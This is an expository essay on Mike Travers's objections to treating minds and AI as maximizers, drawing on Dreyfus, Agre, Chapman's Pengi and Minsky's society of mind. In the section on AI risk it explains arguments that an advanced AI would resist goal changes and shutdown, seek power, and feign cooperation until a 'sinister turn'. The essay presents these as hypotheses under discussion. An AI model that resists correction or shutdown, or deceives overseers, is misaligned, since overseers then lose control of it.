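# Mike Travers's critique of describing minds and AI systems as optimizers

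## Who Mike Travers is and the view he disputes

Mike Travers is a programmer and essayist who disputes the widespread view that an intelligent mind is a maximizer, meaning that it has a goal, works out which action would serve that goal best, and takes that action. This view is common among rationalists, an online community centred on the forum LessWrong whose members try to improve how people reason and decide. It also underlies a well-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous.

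Travers earned degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1986 and 1988, and then a doctorate there in Media Arts and Sciences. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and Mitchel Resnick supervised his thesis, *Programming with Agents* (1996). In it, Travers thanks the AI researcher Phil Agre as an influence. By 2012 he was a software developer at Collaborative Drug Discovery. He later contributed to *Inventive Minds* (2019), which pairs Minsky's essays on education with commentary from former students and colleagues.

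Most of Travers's writing on minds is informal. In *Nightmares of Reason*, a December 2010 post on his blog Omniorthogonal, he complains of the "narrow instrumental rationalism" of AI research. A longer guest essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, *Patterns of Refactored Agency* (Travers, 2012), deals with how people decide what counts as an agent. He also has a later online notebook, AMMDI, and comments on LessWrong as mtraven, arguing with rationalists about introspection, politics and the uses of philosophy. He wrote these pieces for different occasions over many years, so a reader has to piece his position together from them, while the view he disputes is much easier to find in one place.

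### Optimization and utility

The best-known source of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays gave LessWrong its start. Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as a kind of optimization, which means searching possibilities for those that score high on some measure. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls arriving at the idea by considering what human intelligence, natural selection, and a device he had invented for a story had in common. He decided that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Many AI researchers had already defined intelligence as solving problems or achieving goals. Yudkowsky wanted a more basic definition, because a goal is already a mental notion and electrons don't have goals.

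He also proposed a way to measure the squeezing. Suppose that 1,024 outcomes are possible, all equally likely if nothing steers events, and rank them from best to worst by the preferences in question. A process that reaches the very best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, that counts as 10 bits of optimization. Landing somewhere in the best four is a target of 1 in 256, or 8 bits, and landing in the better half is worth a single bit. In general

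bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached),

so each further bit means a target half the size. Nothing in the formula depends on how the process works. An engineer and a million years of natural selection can go on the same scale, provided someone can supply the list of possibilities and the ranking.

A ranking gives only the order of the outcomes. To choose under uncertainty an agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and a utility function supplies this: it is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Take someone deciding whether to go for a hike. A hike in the sun has a utility of 10, a hike in the rain 2, and an afternoon at home 5. If the chance of rain is one half, the expected utility of hiking is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

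0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

That is more than 5, so an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest such average, goes hiking. If the chance of rain rises to 80 per cent, the sum becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and the agent stays at home. Its beliefs about the weather have changed, but its preferences are the same. A utility function can rank outcomes by pleasure or money, but also by the welfare of strangers or the number of paperclips they contain.

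In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it is maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that preferences do not run in a circle. Someone who has B, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, should be willing to pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. They would then have B again and be three pennies poorer. Arguments of this type, which show that an agent can be led into sure losses unless it acts as if maximizing expected utility, are called coherence arguments.

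### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who describe minds as maximizers may mean any of four things, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

They may mean that *people are maximizers*, a claim about human psychology that plenty of rationalists doubt. One commenter on the LessWrong post *To What Degree Do We Have Goals* gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as an example of a standard for having goals that humans may not meet, and says that in that case it is easy enough to discard the standard. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work supplies much of the risk argument, does not treat people as tidy maximizers either. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he notes that human goals can be inconsistent and that people sometimes change them willingly. For instance, someone may decide to have a child knowing that they will come to value the child for its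 own sake, though they do not yet.

They may mean that *ideal reasoners are maximizers*, a claim about how one ought to choose. A person can accept this and still fall short of it every day. People usually defend the claim with coherence arguments, motivated by a practical attitude that Yudkowsky sums up as "rationalists should win". *Less Wrong 2008 Articles Summaries*, a digest of early essays, gives his response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the apparently rational choice reliably leaves people worse off. He says that people should change a way of thinking if it keeps producing bad results. But how much an agent loses by being incoherent depends on its surroundings. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probability has little to fear if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and it avoids the effort of making them consistent.

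Another claim is the forecast that *advanced AI will be a maximizer*, or close to one. This could be true even if no human maximizes anything, because engineers might build machines that work differently from people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives three reasons to expect AI systems to be goal-directed before looking for weaknesses in the case. Goal-directed behaviour is useful, so companies will pay for it. Training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it. And coherence arguments may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will become more goal-directed over time.

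The weakest claim is that *one can describe any behaviour as maximizing something*. This is mathematically true, because assigning a utility of 1 to whatever a system actually does and 0 to every alternative makes the system a perfect maximizer. The same method works for a rock or a pair of trousers, so it gives no grounds for predicting what a system will do next, including whether it will gather resources. Travers has no general objection to describing things as if they had aims. In his 2012 essay he recommends the habit, and suggests thinking of the food in the fridge as wanting someone to eat it. But he treats agency there as a way of talking about the world, not as a forecast about machines.

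The forecast also depends on the difference between a system that optimizes and a system produced by optimization. A classic chess program optimizes while it runs. It generates possible moves, looks ahead to the positions they lead to, scores them and plays the move with the best score. A neural network that labels photographs is produced by optimization. During training, an algorithm searches through possible networks by repeatedly measuring the network's errors and adjusting its millions of internal numbers to reduce those errors. The finished network may then compute a label for each picture without searching or comparing alternatives.

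Evolution has the same structure. Natural selection favoured creatures that left many descendants, yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone plans their life around how many descendants they will have. So what a process selects for need not be a goal of what it produces, which may have some other goal or none. But selection can still produce things that have goals. Evolution produced brains that can plan a voyage or a war, and training could likewise produce networks that search and plan.

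### The argument that advanced AI is dangerous

The standard argument for AI risk depends on the forecast about machines but not on the claim about human psychology. Here is the argument in outline.

1. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals.
2. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power, so systems with very different goals will seek it. (This is instrumental convergence.)
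4. Therefore an advanced system whose goal is even slightly wrong is likely to take power from people and use it in ways that are catastrophic for them.

Defenders support the first premise with the reasons that Grace lists. The next two come from Bostrom, who gave both theses their names. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and skill of that kind can serve any end. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other (hence "orthogonal"), with a possible agent at more or less every point. One agent might be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another might want nothing except further decimals of pi. (Travers's blog had its name by 2010, before this paper appeared.)

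Bostrom gives several answers to the objection that a really intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, no amount of knowledge will by itself give the sand-counter a new aim. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a system might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he can still plan very well.

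Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, which leaves open how hard any particular one would be to build. He thinks a simple goal like calculating pi is probably easier to put into a machine than anything resembling human values.

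Even if goals can vary so widely, instrumental convergence offers a way to predict some of what such a system would do. Whatever an agent wants in the future, it is more likely to get it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to protect its goal from alteration, because a later version of itself with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Bostrom adds better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which help with nearly any project.

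Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek resources without limit. An expected-utility maximizer whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips cannot be completely certain, after making them, that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It can use spare resources to check repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking and acquiring the means to check as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent may find expansion not worth the effort if it lacks the technology to gather resources easily or faces rivals as strong as itself.

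People value many things, and a goal that someone writes down or that training instils will probably leave some of them out. Whether this leads to catastrophe depends on how powerful the system is. In a weak system, the omission does little damage. A strong optimizer steers toward a very small set of possible futures, and if its goal gives no weight to clean air, for example, it has no reason to choose futures that have any. Some versions of the argument add that the system will become powerful quickly and will by then resist changes to its goal, so people will not get a second attempt.

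Good behaviour early on would not show that an AI system is safe. A system whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi may cooperate with people, and seem helpful to them, for as long as cooperation yields more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from a world without human beings, then, in Bostrom's words, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

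## Acting without a plan: what Travers takes from Dreyfus, Agre and Chapman

The pi-calculating system in Bostrom's example compares possible futures and picks the one with the most decimals. Travers knew people in graduate school who doubted that minds work this way. He recalls them in his post *Nightmares of Reason*, which begins with Robert McNamara, who ran Ford before becoming US defence secretary and overseeing much of the Vietnam War. Travers had thought of McNamara as a kind of monster but came to see him as a tragic figure whose strengths were "rationality, measurement, and goal-directed action". These strengths served McNamara well until he entered government, where he had to deal with politics and conflict.

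Travers thinks AI grew out of the same cold war rationalism, and that this left it with a small and boring set of models of intelligence. As evidence he cites the state of research in 2010, when robotics and vision, which the field treated as peripheral, kept improving while planning, reasoning and representation seemed stuck on the problems of 20 or 30 years before. In the same post he complains that much of the left reacted to Vietnam by abandoning reason for "new age nostrums", so he is not calling for less reason.

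This argument is weak, because an idea can come from the Pentagon and still be true, and McNamara's failure may show only that he measured the wrong things. Travers also doesn't explain what is wrong with the field's concept of intelligence, beyond saying that it makes him want to scream. For an explanation, he points to a loose group of reformers, most of whom had left AI for other subjects, and links to two of them, Phil Agre and David Chapman. Chapman then wrote in the comments that he and Agre had been the two young researchers at the MIT AI Lab who encountered continental philosophy, "realized that AI was bogus, and set off to reform it".

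Travers's post does not mention the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, though Chapman mentions him in a later comment. Dreyfus influenced this circle largely through Agre. In his memoir *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls seeking out people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI. Two of them, Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, got him reading the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Travers knew the resulting work firsthand. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) thanks him for comments on a draft.

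### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Dreyfus taught at MIT in the 1960s, and he recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that students from the AI laboratory came to his course on Heidegger. Heidegger practised phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, and paid close attention to ordinary skilled work. He observed, for example, that a carpenter who is hammering well does not think about the hammer. Dreyfus used such observations to argue against the AI programs of the time, which stored facts and rules as symbols and reasoned from them. The fullest version of his argument is in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the last edition of a book first published in 1972.

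A driving instructor may tell a learner to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear when the engine sounds right, often while talking about something else. Dreyfus argues that nobody has found the rules that experts supposedly follow faster and without noticing, and that people assume these rules exist because they think orderly behaviour must come from rules. And if applying a rule always required another rule to determine when the first one applies, nobody could ever start.

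Another problem is working out which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse will usually look at its age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and sometimes that decides the race. A programmer could add both facts to the program, but the list of facts that might matter is endless, and the program would still need a way to pick out the ones that matter today. People manage this, imperfectly, because they already know how to get by in a world of animals, quarrels and money, and they care how things turn out.

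Dreyfus says that Minsky, later Travers's supervisor, expected a programmer to be able to write this background down in a few million facts. Dreyfus thought that more facts would make things worse, since the program would have to search through more of them to find the relevant ones. He also denied that the background consists of facts. Knowing what a chair is includes being able to sit in one and knowing when it would be rude to. He didn't think that people's concerns amount to a list of goals either. Being a good parent affects what someone notices all day, but it is not something they achieve once and are then done with.

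This is a problem for utility functions too. The hiker's calculation in the earlier example was easy because someone had already decided to consider the weather and ignore a friend's birthday, and if Dreyfus is right, that decision required most of the intelligence.

AI researchers were hostile to Dreyfus's argument. Seymour Papert, Minsky's close collaborator at MIT, replied to an early version of it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Chess later exposed a weakness in Dreyfus's position. He held that strong players see which part of the board matters and do not count through thousands of moves, which is probably a fair description. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching some 200 million positions a second. A true account of how people do something does not show that a machine must do it the same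 way. Dreyfus's account still counts against the claim that people are maximizers, and against assuming that a machine built on a false picture of people will cope outside a board game.

### Agre's alternative to planning

Agre came to similar conclusions partly by watching himself do housework. To collect examples of real-life planning, he kept detailed notes on episodes such as silverware slipping towards the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. The episodes looked so little like the planning described in AI textbooks that he wrote a doctoral thesis arguing against that account of planning.

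The textbook idea goes back to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They thought of a plan as essentially a computer program in the head. A person starts with a goal, picks or builds a plan for reaching it, and executes the plan. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) says that anyone who thinks all activity works this way must also believe that activity is organized only because the agent has a representation of it, that surprises are marginal, and that life is a series of problems in a hostile world. Agre himself held that everyday life is mostly routine, that people improvise their way through it, and that the world is on the whole benign, in that kettles, for example, stay where people leave them.

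Long plans often fail in a changing world. Suppose that at each step of a plan there is a 95 per cent chance, independent of the other steps, that things are as the planner assumed. A twenty-step plan then has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, chance of finishing without a surprise. A planner can add branches for everything that might go wrong, but the branches multiply quickly. It can also make a new plan after every surprise, but planning is slow, and the world may change again before it finishes.

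Agre's solution was to decide what to do afresh at every moment, which he called a *running argument*. Some rules proposed actions, others objected, and the program took the action that survived the objections. It repeated the argument a moment later, so if someone had moved the kettle, it chose a different action. Hardly any moments are entirely new, so the program did not have to reason from scratch each time, which would have been hopelessly slow. It recorded the reasons for each conclusion, so it could restore the conclusion when the same reasons held again and withdraw it when one of them no longer did.

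In his account, people do make plans, but a plan is one resource among many. A person with a recipe, for example, still has to work out what "until golden" means for the onions in their pan.

Agre's other proposal was about how a program refers to things. The usual method gives each object a name, so a program playing a game with bees in it might store the position and direction of BEE-17, BEE-18 and every other bee. Agre preferred what he called *deictic representation* (from the Greek for pointing), which picks things out by their relation to the agent and their part in what it is doing. Instead of BEE-17, the program has *the bee chasing me*. If another bee takes over the chase, *the bee chasing me* refers to the new one, and the same response still works without the program having to track which bee is which.

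Agre thought that tracking the identity of objects was nearly always a hindrance. He has a point about dishes and bees, but a lender needs to know which of two identical twins borrowed the money. Agre also allowed that agents might use other kinds of representation, including language.

### Pengi

Chapman wrote Pengi, the program that made these ideas known, and Agre gave him some help towards the end. Pengi plays a video game called Pengo, in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kick a block, which slides away and kills any bee in its path. Bees can kick blocks too.

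Pengi has a visual system, which can place a few markers on the screen, and a central system, which gets its information about the game through those markers. One marker might sit on *the bee I am attacking* and another on *the block I could kick at it*. The central system is a fixed circuit that receives signals about the marked things, and each signal helps to switch possible actions on or off. If the block is in line with the bee and the penguin is behind the block, the circuit proposes a kick. If another bee has come too close, a different part of the circuit overrules the kick and the penguin runs. Then the process repeats. Pengi never builds a list of future moves, but someone who watched the penguin go round behind a block, wait and kick it at a bee would naturally say that Pengi had planned the attack.

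Pengi contains no statement that bees should die, but Chapman and Agre wanted it to kill bees and wired it accordingly. So the goal was in the process that produced Pengi, as with natural selection and reproduction. The goal's location matters little for predicting ordinary play, since asking what would kill the nearest bee works well enough. It matters more in situations the designers did not foresee. A system that represented its goal and searched for ways to reach it might find a new way, while Pengi has only the responses its circuit provides. Chapman lists blindness to certain kinds of novelty among Pengi's faults, and admits that it can play only one game and does not improve with practice.

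Agre was a harsher critic, and came to think that Pengi had kept some of the assumptions he was trying to escape. The program has a view of the whole game from above, like a reader looking at a diagram, and it has no body that would put some things near it and others out of sight. In his 2007 essay, Dreyfus objects that Pengi responds to a nearby block because a rule specifies the response, so it neither has a skill nor learns one.

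Even a perfect Pengi would be limited evidence against maximizers. Agre rejects plans, but he says that activity can be rational and goal-directed without being organized by one. An expected-utility maximizer need not have a plan either, since it could decide afresh at every moment, as the hiker might by glancing at the sky. Pengi instead undermines the inference from purposeful, well-ordered behaviour to a mechanism that contains a goal and calculates how to reach it.

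### Ginsberg's objection

The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg thought that systems of this kind could not grow beyond toy problems. In his reply, Chapman said that Ginsberg treated them as giant tables with an action for every situation. A system with *n* on-off sensors can encounter 2ⁿ situations. Ten sensors give a manageable 1,024, but a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many table entries for any brain to store.

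Chapman answered that the same count would show that vision is impossible, since a picture has far more than a hundred pixels. The calculation is correct for an arbitrary table, whose entries are unrelated to each other, but real tasks have structure that a small mechanism can exploit. Pengi also keeps some memory in the positions of its markers, so it is not a table from sensor readings to actions.

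He backed this up with a program, Blockhead, that he wrote in a day. Ginsberg had offered the problem of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", and Chapman made it more general by having Blockhead copy any stack it is shown. Blockhead puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it is copying and finds another block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of that one, it moves them to the table. It adds the block to the copy, moves the marker up one and repeats, stopping when the marker is over empty space. With 45 blocks there are 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 logic gates, because it ignores nearly every difference between them, such as which blocks it has to clear away.

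This refutes the counting argument, but the example is an easy one. Any block can go on the table at any time, so Blockhead can undo any mistake and does not need to look ahead. In chess and surgery, some mistakes cannot be undone. Blockhead's visual system also reads the positions and letters of the blocks directly from the simulation, which avoids the hard problem of vision. Chapman acknowledges that defect and agrees that many tasks require plans. His larger claim is that planners are for solving problems, whereas Pengi was meant "to lead a life".

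### When a metaphor causes the trouble

Agre left computer science for the social sciences, and in his 1997 memoir he tries to explain why the field had such trouble understanding his objections. He thinks this was partly because the word "planning" referred to a few specific kinds of program when used as a technical term, but covered any behaviour with some order or purpose when used to describe people. So when Agre said that people do not live by planning in the technical sense, his colleagues thought he meant that human behaviour has no order at all. When he and Chapman built something different, their colleagues could always say that it had plans too, if one looked at it properly.

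Researchers in this position will misread their field's failures. If a planning program is too slow, the obvious remedy is a faster algorithm or a bigger computer. Nobody concludes that activity might not consist of planning, because the field never presented planning as a claim that could be wrong. *Critical Technical Practice and Democracy* (2017) describes Agre's complaint similarly, saying that researchers had philosophies of mind but did not treat their programs as tests of them. Agre wanted engineers to do this testing as part of their work, rather than have philosophers take over. Northeastern University Library's *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* page quotes a line about having "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique. The blog post *Agre on minds and hands* (2014) approaches Agre through Jethro Masis's reassessment, *Making AI Philosophical Again*,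 and values him for insisting that people learn about ideas by trying to build things with them.

Like "planning", "optimizer" has a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense fits a chess program that scores possible moves, while the broad sense, used in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also fits natural selection. Pengi is an optimizer in the broad sense too, since it survives in positions where random moves would soon kill the penguin. That doesn't mean that Pengi compares futures, or that it would try to stop someone from unplugging it. Yudkowsky has a better defence than the planning theorists had, because he gave a formula for the broad sense, whereas Miller and his colleagues defined a plan as a kind of "process" and left "process" undefined. But the formula measures only results, so claims about a system's inner workings need separate evidence.

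Agre was writing about planning, and neither he nor Travers spells out this extension to optimization. But it fits what both say about the cold war. Agre, following the historian Paul Edwards, describes a worldview in which minds are nodes in a command structure that runs on rational analysis and optimization. This is very close to Travers's portrayal of McNamara.

Agre's method has a weakness, however. He recommends working out what practical trouble a mistaken idea should cause and then looking for it. If the trouble does not appear, he suggests asking why people have overlooked it. That is sometimes good advice, but a critic who always follows it can never be shown to be wrong. In 2010 Travers could point to decades of little progress in planning and reasoning. If that stagnation was evidence against the field's idea of intelligence, rapid progress must be some evidence for it.

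### Agents that finish long tasks

AI systems have improved a great deal since. The evaluation group METR measures them by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. On METR's original chart this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Many of the tasks involve software, and these clearly pose a problem of relevance, because a system has to work out which of thousands of lines of code are related to a fault.

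But Dreyfus was criticizing the attempt to write down common sense as rules and facts, and nobody built these systems that way. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, credits the recent advances to learning rather than pre-programming. A language model learns what matters from a huge number of examples, and its makers could not list what it has learned. Dreyfus was right on this point, contrary to many of the people who mocked him.

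Dreyfus was also wrong about the need for a body. He doubted that neural networks would generalize as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. In 2007 he still said that a machine would need a model of a body much like ours, with its pleasures and pains, before things could be significant for it as they are for us. Language models have no such body, yet they handle relevance well enough to finish long software tasks. They may pick up human concerns from the human writing they learn from, but that means a machine can get much of the background without living the life that produced it.

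How much of it is less clear. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a project. Its two-hour tasks are what a new hire could do in two hours. METR (2026) also warns against delegating every task shorter than the time horizon, since some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Dreyfus would have expected models to struggle with this. Another possible explanation is that developers can easily train a model on tasks that a computer can mark, but nobody can automatically mark a research idea. If that is the cause,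 better training methods may close the gap.

Agre and Chapman's account of how agents work fits software agents rather well. A typical software agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. It often writes a plan, then rereads and changes it as it goes, which is close to Chapman's description of how people use plans. But developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that actions leading to high scores become more likely. Much of the models' skill at improvising therefore comes from optimization, on a scale that Agre and Chapman didn't have to consider when they wired Pengi by hand.

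## Minds as many conflicting processes

Pengi's circuit had to settle conflicts, such as when one part proposed kicking a block and another proposed running away. Marvin Minsky thought that such conflicts occur throughout the human mind. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposed that a mind is made of many small processes, each mindless by itself, which he called *agents*. Economists and writers on AI risk use the same word for a whole person or machine that makes choices, but Minsky meant a part of the mind simple enough to understand as a mechanism.

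One of his examples is drinking tea while talking to friends. Some agents keep hold of the cup, others keep it level, others respond to thirst, and others move the arm. The balancing agents have nothing to do with thirst, and none of them is involved in the conversation. The person drinks the tea because each agent does its own small job.

Yudkowsky had looked for a single thing that human intelligence and natural selection have in common, but Minsky doubted that any single thing would explain a mind. Singh (2003) writes in *Examining the Society of Mind* that work on a block-building program had shown that no one method was enough. Minsky therefore expected to find a great variety of mechanisms and, as Singh notes, did not look for a universal method of inference or a unifying mathematical theory.

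### Builder and Wrecker

Minsky's main example is a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers solely by switching on other agents. One chooses a place for the tower, one adds a block, and one decides whether the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block relies on agents that find a block, get it and put it on top, and these rely on others for seeing, grasping and moving.

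Another agent, Wrecker, knocks towers down, and it may switch Builder on to get one. The two conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. Both work under an agent called Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls for control of the child's play. Above these is Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

Minsky's rule for such disputes is the principle of noncompromise, quoted in full in *The Society of Mind*, a set of MIT course slides (Muco, 2015). The longer a conflict lasts among the agents under a larger agent, the weaker that larger agent becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks weakens and the child may pick up a doll. If the trouble spreads upwards, Play weakens too, and the child wanders off to find food. Nothing in the child's mind has compared blocks with food and found food better. Minsky thought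 only larger groups of agents could negotiate a compromise, because agents as small as Builder and Wrecker know too little about each other.

It is hard to say what the child as a whole is trying to achieve. "To have fun" is a fair summary of the afternoon, but no agent stores that goal or checks whether a move would serve it. Minsky's theory predicts that an inner dispute about blocks should make the child more likely to leave for food, even if the child is no hungrier and the food is no better. An economist might say that the child has a utility function that changes with hunger and boredom, but this would not predict the same effect. The economist could add a dislike of inner disputes to the function, but would probably think to do so only after reading Minsky. Minsky's child is imaginary, however, so the story gives no evidence that real children work this way.

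### How Minsky explains goals

Minsky still treated goals as real, and he proposed a mechanism for them, the *difference-engine*. He adapted it from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. A difference-engine contains a description of a desired situation and agents that respond to particular differences between that situation and the present one. Each agent acts in a way that tends to reduce the difference that triggered it.

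Suppose the description is of a red block on top of a blue one. If the red block is across the room, the difference in position activates an agent that fetches it. If a green block is already on the blue one, that difference activates another agent that removes the green block. Someone who keeps putting the green block back will see the machine remove it each time, and will naturally say that the machine wants the red block on the blue one. On Minsky's account this is correct, because the machine contains a description of the result and works towards it.

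Unlike an expected-utility maximizer, a difference-engine doesn't rank all possible outcomes or weigh them by probability. It also stops once no differences remain between the current situation and its description of the goal, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker. A mind may contain many difference-engines with incompatible goal descriptions, so a real goal can belong to only part of the mind.

Minsky thought that computers had too few goals. In *Part VI. Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, he complains that programmers usually tell a computer what to do without telling it what they want to achieve, so the program cannot check whether it has succeeded or what resources that took. He also gave plans a larger role than Agre and Chapman did. His example is reaching for a ringing telephone, which takes less than a second. The hand has to slow down and take the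 right shape before it touches the phone. Because people need about a fifth of a second to react to anything unexpected, Minsky argues that these movements require a plan, and that anyone who relied on reacting would keep having accidents.

### Conflict in Travers's programs

Travers took the idea of agents from Minsky, but used it in his thesis to help children and other beginners write programs full of creatures that move and respond to each other. For Travers, an agent is any part of a program "designed to be seen as animate", so whether something counts as an agent depends partly on how people are meant to see it. When a frog catches a fly, most people would say that the frog acted, but one could also describe the fly as the cause and the movement of the frog's tongue as the effect. Travers concludes that seeing things as animate is a way of thinking about them that helps people explain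 events and tell simple stories.

But Travers thought the goals in his programs were more than a way of talking. He says giving agents explicit goals is the most important technique for making them seem animate. In one of his systems, each agent contains a condition and keeps acting until the condition is true. A small face beside it frowns while the condition is false and smiles when it is true. This is close to a difference-engine, and Travers quotes the ethologist Robert Hinde's remark that a goal is a situation that ends a sequence of behaviour.

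His most advanced system, Dynamic Agents, also settles conflicts between agents. Each agent has a *determination* between 0 and 1. If two agents try to change the same thing in incompatible ways, such as moving a hand to two different places, the one with more determination succeeds and the other fails.

Travers wrote his own version of Minsky's child playing with blocks. An agent called *build* has a determination of 1, and *wreck* has 0.9. Both are active from the start, but build wins whenever they both try to use the hand. Once the tower is tall enough, build stops and wreck scatters the blocks. Sometimes wreck gets control of the hand earlier, while build is busy with the marker it uses to look for blocks. Travers calls this an implementation of "unconscious destructive urges" and says he considers it a feature.

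His simulated ant shows even more clearly that the whole need not have an achievable goal. Its three tasks, in order of priority, are to eat any food underneath it, avoid walls, and find food. The eating task is complete when there is no food under the ant, and the finding task is complete when there is. The agent in charge of all three can therefore never be satisfied, as Travers points out in a footnote, but the ant still feeds itself.

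The system cannot resolve some other conflicts. Travers describes a drawing in which one rectangle must stay inside another. If the user enlarges the inner rectangle, both may slide left until they leave the screen. Each agent's correction undoes another's work, but because the agents change different quantities, the program does not detect a conflict and so does not use the determination numbers to settle it. Travers considered letting agents undo their actions, or adding a separate agent to watch for loops, an idea he took from Minsky. He had tried both in earlier versions but found them too hard to fit into the system.

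The determination numbers control which agent gets its way and don't measure how good the outcomes are, so they aren't utilities, though they may look like them because they put every agent on a single scale. The difference between 1 and 0.9 does not mean that a standing tower is worth a little more than a fallen one. Travers admits that such numbers are hard to interpret. His programs are also very small, so although they show that conflicting parts can produce sensible behaviour, they don't show that people are built the same way.

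### Reports of one's own goals

Perhaps the most obvious evidence against Minsky is that people do not usually feel like a crowd of competing processes. Most would say that they have goals and act on them. In comments on LessWrong, Travers attacked this kind of introspective evidence. Defending an article that another user had linked to, he said that introspection is "literally impossible", because people have no better access to their own brain processes than to a random stranger's. In his view, people who feel they are looking inward are building a model of themselves, much as they would of somebody else. He later admitted that he had exaggerated a bit, and said that people can introspect only weakly.

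Minsky gives another reason for caution in *6.3 Intentions and Goals*, a section of *The Emotion Machine*. He suspects that people feel they are choosing their goals mostly when two or more goals become active at once and conflict. If so, the feeling of being in charge comes from unusual moments and is a poor guide to how the mind works the rest of the time. People's reports about their own minds may also be biased. In a line quoted in the discussion of *To What Degree Do We Have Goals*, the writer admits that his words are allied with "the conscious faction of my mind".

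These doubts weaken people's reports about their own thinking as evidence of how their minds work. Someone who says "I compared the flats and took the one that suited me best" may be describing a comparison that never happened. But people can know what they want without knowing how their brains work, and their reports often predict what they do. A person who says she wants to move house is more likely than her neighbours to go to viewings. Economists also usually infer utilities from choices, so the theory that people are maximizers doesn't depend on introspection.

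The doubts about introspection also weaken the case on Travers's own side. Reports of feeling torn between two desires rely on introspection, as does much of what Dreyfus says about skilled driving. Agre's notes on washing dishes are less affected, because they partly record what he did.

### The money pump

Even if people are made of conflicting parts, that may be a bad way to be made. Suppose a child has three parts, Noise, Build and Cuddle, and can have a drum, some blocks or a doll. Noise likes the drum best, then the blocks, then the doll. Build prefers the blocks, then the doll, then the drum. Cuddle prefers the doll, then the drum, then the blocks. Each part's preferences are consistent. The child starts with the blocks, settles every choice by a majority vote of the parts, and will pay $1 for any swap that wins the vote.

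| Gives up | Gets | Parts in favour | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Drum | Noise, Cuddle | $1 |
| Drum | Doll | Build, Cuddle | $2 |
| Doll | Blocks | Noise, Build | $3 |

After three swaps the child has the blocks again and is $3 poorer. As a whole, the child prefers the drum to the blocks, the blocks to the doll and the doll to the drum, though no single part has circular preferences. Minsky's agents don't vote, but a mind's preferences can be circular in the same way whenever different parts win different choices.

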